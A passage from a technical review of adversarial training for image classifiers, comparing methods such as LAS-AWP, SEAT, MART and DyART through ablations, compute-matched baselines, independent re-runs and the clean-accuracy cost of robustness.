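| Gain from LAS | 1.89 | 1.62 | |

LAS-AWP is 3.83 points ahead of plain adversarial training, and LAS accounts for a little under half of that. Comparing LAS-AWP only with MART or TRADES therefore attributes to LAS much of the gain that comes from AWP.

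This layout also gives more precise estimates, because all four runs contribute to the estimate of each effect. The average gain from LAS is 1.76 points. With a seed spread of 0.39 per run, the standard error of that gain is also 0.39, compared with 0.55 for a single pair of runs.

It is less clear whether the gains from LAS and AWP overlap. On CIFAR-100, LAS added 1.17 points without AWP and 1.91 with it. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes, LAS added 2.96 points without AWP and 1.08 with it. If results vary between seeds as much as they do on CIFAR-10, the difference between two such gains has a standard error of about 0.78 points, so only the Tiny ImageNet result suggests an overlap.

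Two further controls would show why LAS helps. One would train with a fixed radius as large as those LAS uses most often late in training, and the other would draw attack settings at random from the same range as LAS. If either matched LAS, the strategy network would not be necessary. All runs should also use the same weight decay, which the published runs may not have done.

### Should the baseline get the extra time?

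LAS took 104 minutes (40%) longer than plain adversarial training on ResNet-18. Comparing the two after the same number of passes isolates the effect of the method, but someone with a fixed amount of computing time could use those minutes for something else.

Longer training would be a poor use of the extra time. When Gowal and colleagues trained without extra images, doubling the number of passes from 200 to 400 lowered robust accuracy. The baseline could instead use about 14 attack steps per image rather than ten, or a somewhat larger network. It could also add AWP, which gained 2.21 points on WRN-34-10 for about 8% more time. LAS gained 1.89 points for about 40% more time, if it slows training on this larger network about as much as on the smaller one. A fair report would compare the methods once with equal passes and once with equal time. For the equal-time comparison, the baseline's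 team would use validation images to decide how to use the extra minutes.

A fair comparison should also count tuning time. Jia and colleagues spent 2,926 minutes training five networks to choose how often to update the strategy network. The same time would allow eleven runs of plain adversarial training, enough to try several values of weight decay for the baseline. Weight decay can change robust accuracy by more than five points on WRN-34-10.

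### Which rankings survived controlled re-runs?

The largest reversal comes from Brooks and colleagues, who compared a simple and a complex way of increasing each image's distance from the decision boundary. The simple loss estimates this distance with a linear approximation. The complex method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), searches for the nearest boundary point and concentrates on the images closest to the boundary. They added parts of DyART to the simple loss one at a time, using VGG-16, an older and smaller type of network. The table shows the results for DyART and the strongest version of the simple loss, in percent.

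| Method | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loss with two additions | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

The simple method leads by almost 16 points under APGD with cross-entropy but has practically no robustness under AutoAttack. Brooks and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy under PGD and settings by accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, so their search favored networks that resisted these attacks. They still credit the two additions, a period of ordinary training and an exponential penalty, with greatly improving robustness, a conclusion based only on accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy.

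The study also tuned the two methods unequally. It searched 36 combinations of settings for the simple loss. For DyART, it ran 15 short trials and ten full runs, and copied the method's own parameters from the original paper. The study doesn't report variation across seeds, but neither chance nor tuning could explain a fall from 49.26% to 0.13% on the same network.

Hu and colleagues re-ran several of the methods discussed here on WRN-34-10, each with its official implementation. The table gives their results in percent.

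| Method | PGD-20, best | AA, best | AA, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT | 59.25 | 54.82 | 47.95 |
| AWP | 58.18 | 53.51 | 52.21 |
| MART | 56.24 | 53.02 | 45.74 |
| PGD-AT with averaging | 57.78 | 52.79 | 49.88 |
| TRADES | 55.48 | 51.28 | 49.12 |
| PGD-AT | 48.93 | 45.62 | 41.99 |
| GAIRAT | 57.63 | 43.49 | 43.18 |

GAIRAT's robust accuracy still fell sharply under AutoAttack, as it had in Kanai and colleagues' repeated runs. AWP still beat MART, but by 0.49 points at the best checkpoints, compared with nearly three points in earlier papers.

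SEAT beats ordinary averaging by 2.03 points at the best checkpoints but trails it by 1.93 at the last ones. Hu and colleagues think SEAT overfits more because its average gives recent weights more influence, whereas the ordinary average counts all the included states equally. Their own method takes the median of each weight instead of the average, and its robust accuracy fell only from 55.20% at the best checkpoint to 54.26% at the last. Because each method kept its own settings, the study cannot show how much of SEAT's decline comes from the averaging rule.

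MART's lead over plain adversarial training is the least stable result. The lead here is 7.40 points, but the baseline of 45.62% is 6.57 points below what Pang and colleagues reached on the same type of network. With the averaged baseline, the lead shrinks to 0.23 points. Neither Kanai and colleagues nor Du and colleagues found a lead in their re-runs. The comparisons with stronger baselines give no reason to prefer MART for accuracy under AutoAttack.

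Pan and Yao's benchmark offers the best-controlled ranking, although it includes none of the three running cases, only averaged PGD training, which resembles SEAT. On CIFAR-10, averaged PGD training beat LIET, a single-step method, by 0.50 points under AutoAttack, about four times the gap's standard error over three seeds. LIET led by 1.84 points under PGD-20 and needed only 37% of the training time, so many users might reasonably prefer it.

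The top of the ranking was the same on CIFAR-100, where averaged PGD training again led LIET, by 0.26 points. But NuAT fell from second on CIFAR-10, with 50.10%, to last on CIFAR-100, with 14.41%. Pan and Yao say that the rankings are broadly the same across datasets, which is true for many methods but not for NuAT.

None of these studies re-ran LAS-AWP, so its ranking still depends on the original team's experiments.

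### The clean accuracy that robustness costs

Papers on robust training usually report accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) but rarely show what the same network would achieve with ordinary training. Bunzel calculated the difference for the RobustBench entries in July 2026. The clean accuracy of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 is on average 12.01 points below that of the best ordinarily trained classifier. The average gap is 7.59 points when each network is compared with an ordinarily trained one of the same or a similar design, so roughly a third of the first gap comes from the choice of network.

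The leading entries now lose less clean accuracy than earlier ones did. The ten most robust networks average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier. Extra and generated images probably explain much of this improvement, so it does not show that newer training methods themselves reduce the loss.

The importance of the loss depends on how often attacks occur. Carlini and colleagues point out that if attacks are rare and errors under attack are not costly, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. Suppose a share $q$ of all images is attacked, every mistake is equally costly, and an ordinary network fails on every attacked image. If robust training costs $C$ points of clean accuracy and gives a robust accuracy of $R$, the two networks make equally many mistakes when

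$$q=\frac{C}{C+R}.$$

The table applies this to the running examples. It uses 96.0%, Bunzel's figure for an ordinary WRN-28-10, as the reference for all three networks because they are close in size.

| Method | Clean (%) | Clean loss (points) | AA (%) | Break-even share of attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-AWP, WRN-34-10 | 87.74 | 8.26 | 55.52 | 13% |
| SEAT, WRN-32-10 | 86.44 | 9.56 | 55.67 | 15% |
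| MART, WRN-34-10 | 84.17 | 11.83 | 51.10 | 19% |

The ordinary network makes fewer mistakes than any of these if fewer than about one image in eight is attacked. SEAT and LAS-AWP also differ slightly in this comparison, although their robust accuracies are almost equal. But their 1.30-point difference in clean accuracy could easily be chance, since clean accuracy varied by 1.20 points between seeds in one study by Gowal and colleagues.

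Bunzel avoids combining clean and robust accuracy into one score because any weighting hides information. Tuning still requires a rule for balancing the two, since a search for robustness alone may lower clean accuracy too much. Duesterwald and colleagues limit the loss of clean accuracy and maximize robustness within that limit. This rule would also work for comparing methods.

VanillaBench's comparisons are also imperfect, because its figures for ordinary networks come from other projects with different training recipes. For 55 of the 96 matched CIFAR-10 entries, it uses a related design because no figure exists for the exact one. The 41 exact matches give a similar average loss of 7.92 points, so the substitutes do not seem to distort the overall result. A team testing an individual method can avoid the problem by training the same network on unaltered images with the recipe it used for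 the method, which takes only roughly a tenth of the computation of a ten-step adversarial run.
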